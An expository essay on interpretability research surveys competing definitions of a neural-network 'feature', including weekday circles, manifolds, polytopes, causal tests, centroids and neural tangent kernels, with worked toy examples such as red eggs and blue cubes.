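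The circle would be useful for arithmetic because adding days becomes a rotation. If the seven days are evenly spaced, each step is about 51 degrees, so "two days after Saturday" is a turn of about 103 degrees, past Sunday to Monday, with no special rule for the end of the week. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that the models use them to answer such questions. They also reported that times of day shift a weekday's position on the circle slightly towards its neighbours, as if the circle represented continuous time.

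Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute the last point. In Llama 3.1 8B, mentioning a time of day moved a weekday's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activations along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train, but pushing them in another direction changed it by one or two hours.

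When Gupta and colleagues moved the activations around the circle in an early layer, the output stayed nearly constant close to each day and changed quickly in between. Weekdays in ordinary text also fell into seven clusters with empty space between them. The model seems to have seven states arranged in a circle rather than a continuous ring. Seven ordered points are still enough for adding days, but when a smooth curve is drawn through a few points, the positions between them may not mean anything.

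More general curved shapes are called manifolds, and they may explain some of the trouble with dictionaries. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that a sparse autoencoder can capture a manifold in two ways. A small group of latents can span the space that contains the whole shape, or many latents can each cover a small piece of it. In the second case, every latent looks like a separate feature. Since there are many ways to cut up a curve or choose axes for a plane, different runs could easily learn different latents for the same shape.

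### Polytopes

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) raises a more basic objection to treating features as directions. If a direction were the right unit, doubling an activation along it should double its effects and change nothing else. In a network with ReLUs, doubling the activation may instead switch later neurons on or off.

For example, suppose two later neurons compute max(0, *a*) and max(0, *a* − 1), where *a* is the activation along some direction. At *a* = 1 their outputs are (1, 0), and at *a* = 2 they are (2, 1). Doubling *a* therefore changes the direction of the output vector as well as its length.

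The alternative is to divide activation space into regions, called polytopes, within which the same later neurons are active. Inside one region, the rest of a pure ReLU network computes a weighted sum plus a constant, so a step of a given size along a direction has the same effect on the output wherever it starts. But a network can have too many regions to label one by one. Ten neurons can be on or off in up to 1,024 combinations, and thirty in up to about a billion.

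Directions are still far more practical, and they may work well within the range of activations that ordinary inputs produce. The objection matters most when researchers amplify a latent far beyond that range, where the same direction can have different effects.

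## Which definitions of a feature have been proposed, and where does each fall short?

Researchers have proposed several incompatible definitions of a feature. Some define it by the input, some by the network's own calculations, and some by what a researcher can do with it. Experiments can show how a network's activations are arranged, but whether a neuron, a latent or a circle representing the days of the week counts as a feature depends on the definition.

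### What should a definition do?

Elhage and colleagues test their definitions on a few cases. A definition should count "cat" and "car" as features, but not "cat + car", a quantity that rises when a picture contains either, or "cat − car", which rises for cats and falls for cars. Both of these seem to be mixtures of features. The definition should also include a chemical structure that no chemist yet understands, if AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, relies on it.

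A definition should therefore exclude arbitrary mixtures but allow features that people do not understand. To avoid circularity, it should not require us to recognise features already. It should be testable, so that an experiment could show that a candidate is not a feature. It should also specify whether the network has to use the feature, or whether it is enough that a researcher can read it from the activations.

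Excluding mixtures without relying on human understanding is hard. "Cat + car" looks arbitrary because people have little use for it, but a network that detects obstacles on driveways might use it constantly. Researchers disagree about whether even the best-known mixture, GoogLeNet's cat-and-car unit, is arbitrary. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and others misread this unit and similar cases. He attributes most of them to a more orderly pattern that he calls recursive generalisation. If he is right, a definition that rules out such units in advance would rule out real features.

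Tests for features can also give false positives. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain signals that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because it tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn of similar false discoveries in AI, where common methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Layer 4a of GoogLeNet has 100,352 neurons, so if a meaningless neuron has a one in a thousand chance of passing a test, about 100 could pass.

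Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against a stated alternative. For a definition of a feature, the obvious alternative is an untrained network. If directions in an untrained network satisfy the definition as easily as directions in a trained one, the definition doesn't capture what training adds.

### Any function, a property people understand, or a neuron in a larger network

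The broadest definition that Elhage and colleagues consider makes any function of the input a feature. It is precise and not circular, and it includes the unknown protein structure, but it also includes "cat + car" and everything else that anyone could calculate from a picture. Four yes-or-no facts about a picture can combine in 16 ways, which allows 65,536 yes-or-no functions, all of which would be features. The definition also doesn't mention the network, so a function would count even if no network had ever computed it.

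Elhage and colleagues reject this definition because the features they observe seem to be basic abstractions for reasoning about the data, and the same features form in different networks.

Another option is to define a feature as a property of the input that people can understand. This fits curves, dog heads and the other examples that made researchers interested in features, and studies with human participants can test whether a property qualifies. But it excludes a protein structure that a network detects and chemists haven't yet identified. It also implies that GoogLeNet's high-low frequency detectors became feature detectors only when Olah and colleagues made sense of them, even though the network hadn't changed.

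The definition also excludes mixtures less well than it seems to. "A cat or a car" is a bad candidate because it seems unnatural, but it is easy to understand, and the definition doesn't explain what makes a property unnatural. The definition also doesn't require the network to use the property, and a network can contain information about an understandable property without using it.

For most of their paper, Elhage and colleagues take a feature to be a property for which any sufficiently large network would reliably set aside a neuron. Curves qualify because curve detectors appear in many vision models. Where today's networks have only a polysemantic neuron that responds to both cats and cars, the hope is that a larger network would have a separate neuron for each. "Cat + car" would then not qualify, because no network would need a neuron for it, while the protein structure could qualify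 whether or not anyone understood it.

This definition handles all the test cases, but Elhage and colleagues concede that it is slightly circular. To decide whether a neuron is set aside for one property, we must already be able to tell one property from a mixture of two, which is what the definition was supposed to let us do. The phrase "sufficiently large" also makes it impossible to rule out any candidate, because if no existing network has a neuron for some property, a supporter can reply that the networks were too small.

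Whether a property gets its own neuron may depend on the network's design as well as its size. Almost none of the neurons in GoogLeNet's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata reports that changing the architecture, while keeping the model size and training data the same, made 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. He calls his overall account a working hypothesis, and "easy to interpret" is partly a matter of judgement. If the result holds, though, the definition would have to specify which large networks it covers.

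### Variables in the network's algorithm

Interpretability researchers often define features as the basic variables of the algorithm that a network carries out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They compare features to subatomic particles, which nobody can see directly and which physicists had to posit to explain what they could see. They do not assume that features are directions or have any other particular form.

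This definition works very well in theory. If the algorithm has separate variables for cats and cars, "cat + car" is not a feature. A variable can exist without people understanding it, and the network must use it, because otherwise it would not be part of the algorithm. But a network may not have one clean algorithm, and if it does, researchers may not recognise it.

Networks trained on modular addition show how hard this can be. Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers found that a small network represented each number by sines and cosines, like positions around a circle, and concluded that its middle layer multiplied them. They checked this by running every possible input. But how did the layer multiply, when its neurons could only add and apply a ReLU? One hypothesis was that it approximated squares and used the identity

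*ab* = ((*a* + *b*)² − (*a* − *b*)²) / 4

With *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. Later work replaced this hypothesis with the idea that the layer's neurons together approximate a trigonometric integral.

Although researchers could test the network on every input, the basic steps they proposed changed, while "it multiplies" remained a good description throughout. Researchers seem able to confidently identify features as variables of the true algorithm only in small networks trained on tasks of this kind. For a large language model, the definition describes what researchers would like to find but gives them no way to check whether they have found it.

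### Red eggs and blue cubes

Someone who knew everything about a layer might still have to choose between several lists of its features. For example, a researcher might study one layer of a network that classifies pictures as red eggs, blue eggs, red cubes or blue cubes. The researcher might use 20 pictures, five of each object, and find that two numbers account for most of the network's behaviour.

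| Object | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red egg | 1 | 1 |
| Blue egg | −1 | 1 |
| Red cube | 1 | −1 |
| Blue cube | −1 | −1 |

The logit for "red egg" is colour plus shape. It is 2 for a red egg, 0 for a blue egg or a red cube, and −2 for a blue cube. The other three logits work the same way with the signs changed.

The researcher could list two features for the layer, colour and shape, which seems the obvious choice. The layer also has a direction for each kind of object, such as (1, 1) for red eggs and (−1, 1) for blue eggs, so the researcher could list four features. A third list could have 20, one for each picture, with the network's answer to each. All three lists predict the same answers to the 20 pictures.

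Changing the activations does not show whether the features are properties or objects either. To make the network treat a red egg as a blue one, a researcher who takes the features to be properties lowers the colour value by 2, while one who takes them to be objects subtracts (1, 1) for the red egg and adds (−1, 1) for the blue one. Both change the activations by (−2, 0), so the network will respond identically.

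The rest of the network may provide better evidence for choosing between the two lists of features. Suppose a later neuron responds to anything red, whatever its shape. If the features are colour and shape, a single weight from colour explains this. If they are the four objects, the neuron needs equal weights from red eggs and red cubes, and nothing in the list explains why the weights would be equal. A researcher who lists colour and shape would also expect the layer to register the colour of a red pyramid, while one who lists the four objects would have no basis for a prediction about pyramids.

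A sparse autoencoder might still find the objects, because the sparsity penalty can favour a single latent for red eggs, just as it can favour one for German scientists. With enough latents, the autoencoder could give each picture its own latent and also reproduce small details, such as a furry patch on one egg.

The longer lists can be useful. Software testers often divide the possible inputs into classes that a program should treat alike, and test a few inputs from each. A researcher who has confirmed that the layer treats all red eggs alike can similarly test four cases instead of thousands of pictures. Sometimes a list of individual cases is the best description available. For example, no rule gives a celebrity's date of birth, so a network that can correctly output many such dates has probably memorised them one by one.

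One could choose the shortest description that works, which here would be colour and shape. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression, but they point out that a zip file is shorter than the original without being easier to understand. They conclude that an explanation has to compress in a way that helps people understand. Adding this requirement to a definition of features would bring back the reference to human understanding that the algorithm was supposed to make unnecessary.

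### Properties that researchers can read and change

In everyday use, a feature is often a noticeable property of the input that the model represents and that researchers can manipulate to change the model's behaviour in a sensible way. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is a typical example. This definition is probably popular because it is easy to test, but both "noticeable" and "sensible" depend on human judgement. The definition would be hard to apply to the protein structure, because nobody would know which change in AlphaFold's predictions was the sensible one.

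Barez and colleagues define a feature more carefully, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects the model's behaviour related to that concept. The structure can be a direction, a circle or another curved shape. A concept is a distinct, reusable unit of information that we can identify in different contexts.

A concept may have more than one feature. For example, researchers have found a direction that makes language models more or less likely to refuse a request, but the models may also represent refusal in other layers and in other forms.

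The definition makes clear that use matters, and experiments can test it. But the survey is inconsistent about unfamiliar features. It allows concepts that have no natural description in human language, yet it introduces features as representations of "human-interpretable" concepts. The wider reading seems better because it would include the protein structure.

Mixtures such as "cat + car" are a more serious problem. Only the word "distinct" rules them out, and the definition of a concept provides no test of distinctness. We can recognise "a cat or a car" in many contexts as reliably as we can recognise a cat.

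Stricter causal tests do not remove this problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three criteria from earlier work by Harding for deciding whether a pattern of activations represents a property. For dogs, they would work as follows:

- Information: a simple classifier, or probe, can tell from the activations whether the picture contains a dog.
- Use: removing this information makes the network worse at its task.
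- Misrepresentation: copying the information from a picture of a dog into the network's processing of a cat makes the network more likely to mistake the cat for a dog.

The misrepresentation test is the most interesting, because something that represents dogs should also be able to misrepresent them. If the activations cannot misrepresent dogs, they may just be a side effect of having a dog in the picture.

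"Cat + car" could pass all three tests. A probe can detect it, removing it would harm the recognition of both cats and cars, and copying it into the activations for a picture of a tree could make the network classify the picture as a cat or a car. Causal tests can therefore show that a candidate affects the network's output without showing that it is the right unit.

Causal tests are still necessary because a network may not use what a probe can read. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* cites experiments in which probes achieved high accuracy even on randomly assigned labels. In other experiments, how easily a probe could read a property was unrelated to how much the model's task depended on it. A definition based on prediction alone would count all of these properties as features.

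### Features as directions among centroids

*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a characteristic of the input that the network both extracts and uses to form its output. It calls a characteristic spurious if the network extracts it but the output never depends on it.

They point out that separate directions in activation space are not enough to meet this standard. A layer might separate cats from cars perfectly, but if the next layer's weights are all zero, the difference never reaches the output. They therefore look for features in a different space, where each point describes what the network does with an input rather than where the input lies in activation space.

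Walker and colleagues summarise the weights that a ReLU network applies to the activations *a* within one polytope, by adding up the gradients of all the outputs *y*ₖ:

*μ*(*a*) = Σₖ ∂*y*ₖ/∂*a*

They call *μ* the centroid and hypothesize that features are directions in the space of centroids. The same formula gives an approximate summary for networks without ReLUs, such as most language models.

Suppose a layer has two activations, *a*₁ for shape and *a*₂ for colour, and the rest of the network computes *y* = max(0, *a*₁). The centroid is (1, 0) when *a*₁ is positive and (0, 0) when it is negative. The activations encode colour, but red and blue objects of the same shape have identical centroids because the output ignores colour.

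Walker and colleagues tested this idea on small pictures of clothes, which they tinted with ten colours. The colour matched the type of clothing closely in some versions of the data, and loosely or not at all in others. They trained networks to recognise the clothing, then trained probes to recognise the colour. The probes could recover the colour from activations even when it was useless for the task, but from centroids only to the extent that it helped. They trained five separate networks for each setting, so the difference is unlikely to be an accident of training.

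Walker and colleagues also applied centroids to larger models. Earlier researchers had found a neuron in GPT-2 Large that makes the model output "an". When Walker and colleagues measured how much each neuron in that layer affected the centroid for a sentence about picking an apple, this neuron ranked in about the top 0.2%. This is encouraging, but it is only one neuron, it was already known, and it did not rank first.

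Adding up the gradients also loses information. Suppose a property raises the "Siberian husky" logit by 1 and lowers the "Eskimo dog" logit by 1. The two effects cancel, so the centroid doesn't reflect the property, even though it is important for telling the two breeds apart. The definition also gives an odd result for a part of a network without ReLUs. If *y* = 3*a*₁ + 4*a*₂, the centroid is (3, 4) for every input, so it gives no direction that separates one input from another, although the output depends on both activations. A full mathematical description of the polytopes also requires a set of radii, which Walker and colleagues leave for later work.

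The hypothesis also has the problem of mixtures, because it replaces one space of directions with another that has just as many arbitrary combinations. Unlike most other definitions, though, it gives a precise and testable account of how the network uses a feature.

### Features that theorists assume

Much theoretical work takes the features as given instead of defining them. Elhage and colleagues do this in their toy model, as do Peng and colleagues in their theory of atomic features. This is reasonable for studying how a network might store features, or when a dictionary can recover them, but we cannot use it to determine which properties of real photographs are features.

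Causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, makes the stronger assumption that a few underlying factors, such as the sentiment and topic of a review, generated the data. It studies when a method can recover these factors. Even a successful method usually can't determine their order or scale.

This approach makes clear what evidence a claim requires. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the methods cannot recover them as separate factors. Its weakness is that ordinary text does not come with a list of true factors. Even if it did, a network might not represent them, or might represent something else that predicts the next word equally well.

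*Causality is Key* discusses these theories but uses a far more permissive definition. A feature is any subspace (a direction, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent) of a space that represents the activations. Experiments must then determine whether it is interpretable or meaningful. "Cat + car" is therefore a feature, though perhaps not a meaningful one. The definition is clear and assumes very little, but deciding what counts as "meaningful" raises all the same difficulties.

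Researchers who study the mathematics of training have an exact definition of their own. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, contrast it with the definitions in interpretability, which they say generally lack precise mathematics. It starts from the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how similarly a network treats two inputs:

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′)

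Here ∇*f*(*x*) lists how fast the output for *x* changes as each weight changes. These numbers are the features of *x*, and there are about 6.8 million of them for one of GoogLeNet's class logits. The kernel is large when weight changes that raise the output for *x* also raise it for *x*′. The network is learning features if the kernel changes during training; otherwise, training only changes how the network combines the features it already had.

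This definition is neither circular nor limited to what people understand. But Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little interpretability, and the test cases show why. Suppose *c* and *r* measure how much cat and how much car a picture contains. A kernel built from these two features is

*cc*′ + *rr*′

If the features are instead (*c* + *r*)/√2 and (*c* − *r*)/√2, the kernel is

((*c* + *r*)(*c*′ + *r*′) + (*c* − *r*)(*c*′ − *r*′)) / 2 = *cc*′ + *rr*′

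The two kernels are identical, so we cannot use the kernel to determine whether the network has features for cats and cars or for "cat + car" and "cat − car". We can use it to show that a network has learned features, but not to divide those features into units that anyone could label.

In small networks, the same feature can satisfy both approaches. Kunin and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular addition, encoding the numbers with a pattern made of three waves of different strengths. Their theory predicted that the network would learn the waves one at a time, strongest first, and it did. Each wave is a unit that people can understand, and the theory explains when it appears. But the researchers had put those waves into the data themselves, and the theory covers only two-layer networks.

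### Does the field need one definition?

The main argument for a common definition is that it would make results easier to compare. If one team uses "feature" to mean a neuron and another uses it to mean a latent, they can agree on every measurement and still appear to disagree about how many features a model has. The dispute over which sparse autoencoder latents are compounds is hard to settle partly because researchers haven't agreed on what makes a latent basic.

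*Causality is Key* argues that vague terms also let researchers claim more than their evidence supports. Suppose a probe finds a direction in a language model's activations that predicts when the model will refuse a request. This shows that refusal can be read from the activations, but not that the direction causes it. If changing the activations along that direction makes the model refuse more often, the direction has a causal effect on refusal for the prompts tested. The model may still have other mechanisms for refusing, and the effect may not extend to unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A researcher who calls the direction "the refusal feature" in every case doesn't tell readers which of these claims has been tested.

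As a remedy, it proposes that researchers state exactly which quantity they want to know, which changes to the model would reveal it, and which alternative explanations their evidence cannot rule out, instead of agreeing on one official meaning of "feature". For the eggs and cubes, a careful researcher would report that the 20 pictures do not distinguish two properties from four objects.

Elhage and colleagues advise against committing to a definition too early, and later findings support their caution. If everyone had agreed in 2022 that a feature must be a single direction, the circular representations of weekdays and months would not have counted as features, and fewer people might have looked for them. Researchers can also commit to a definition through their choice of method without noticing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed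 that features are directions and that few are active at once.

They also doubt that a single level of detail could suit everyone. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a cruder explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety, and what counts as a good explanation also depends on the concepts its reader already has. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi think an explanation should match the network's internal steps as well as its outputs, so a description can suit its reader and still be wrong about the network.

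Waiting to settle on a definition also has drawbacks. Four years after *Toy Models of Superposition*, researchers have trained dictionaries with millions of latents and commonly call them features, which makes it easy to forget that it is a hypothesis that these latents are features. Barez and colleagues' definition at least requires evidence that a latent affects the model's behaviour, which many published latents lack.

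The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a field can leave a word undefined as long as each study says how it uses it. What a definition must provide also depends on the claim. A developer who wants to detect deception needs a signal that predicts it reliably in new situations, whether or not that signal is one of the model's basic variables. Someone who edits the model needs causal evidence. Someone who claims to have listed all of a model's features needs much more, including a way to tell a single feature from a mixture and to avoid counting the same feature twice. None of the proposed definitions yet provides a reliable test for that on real networks.
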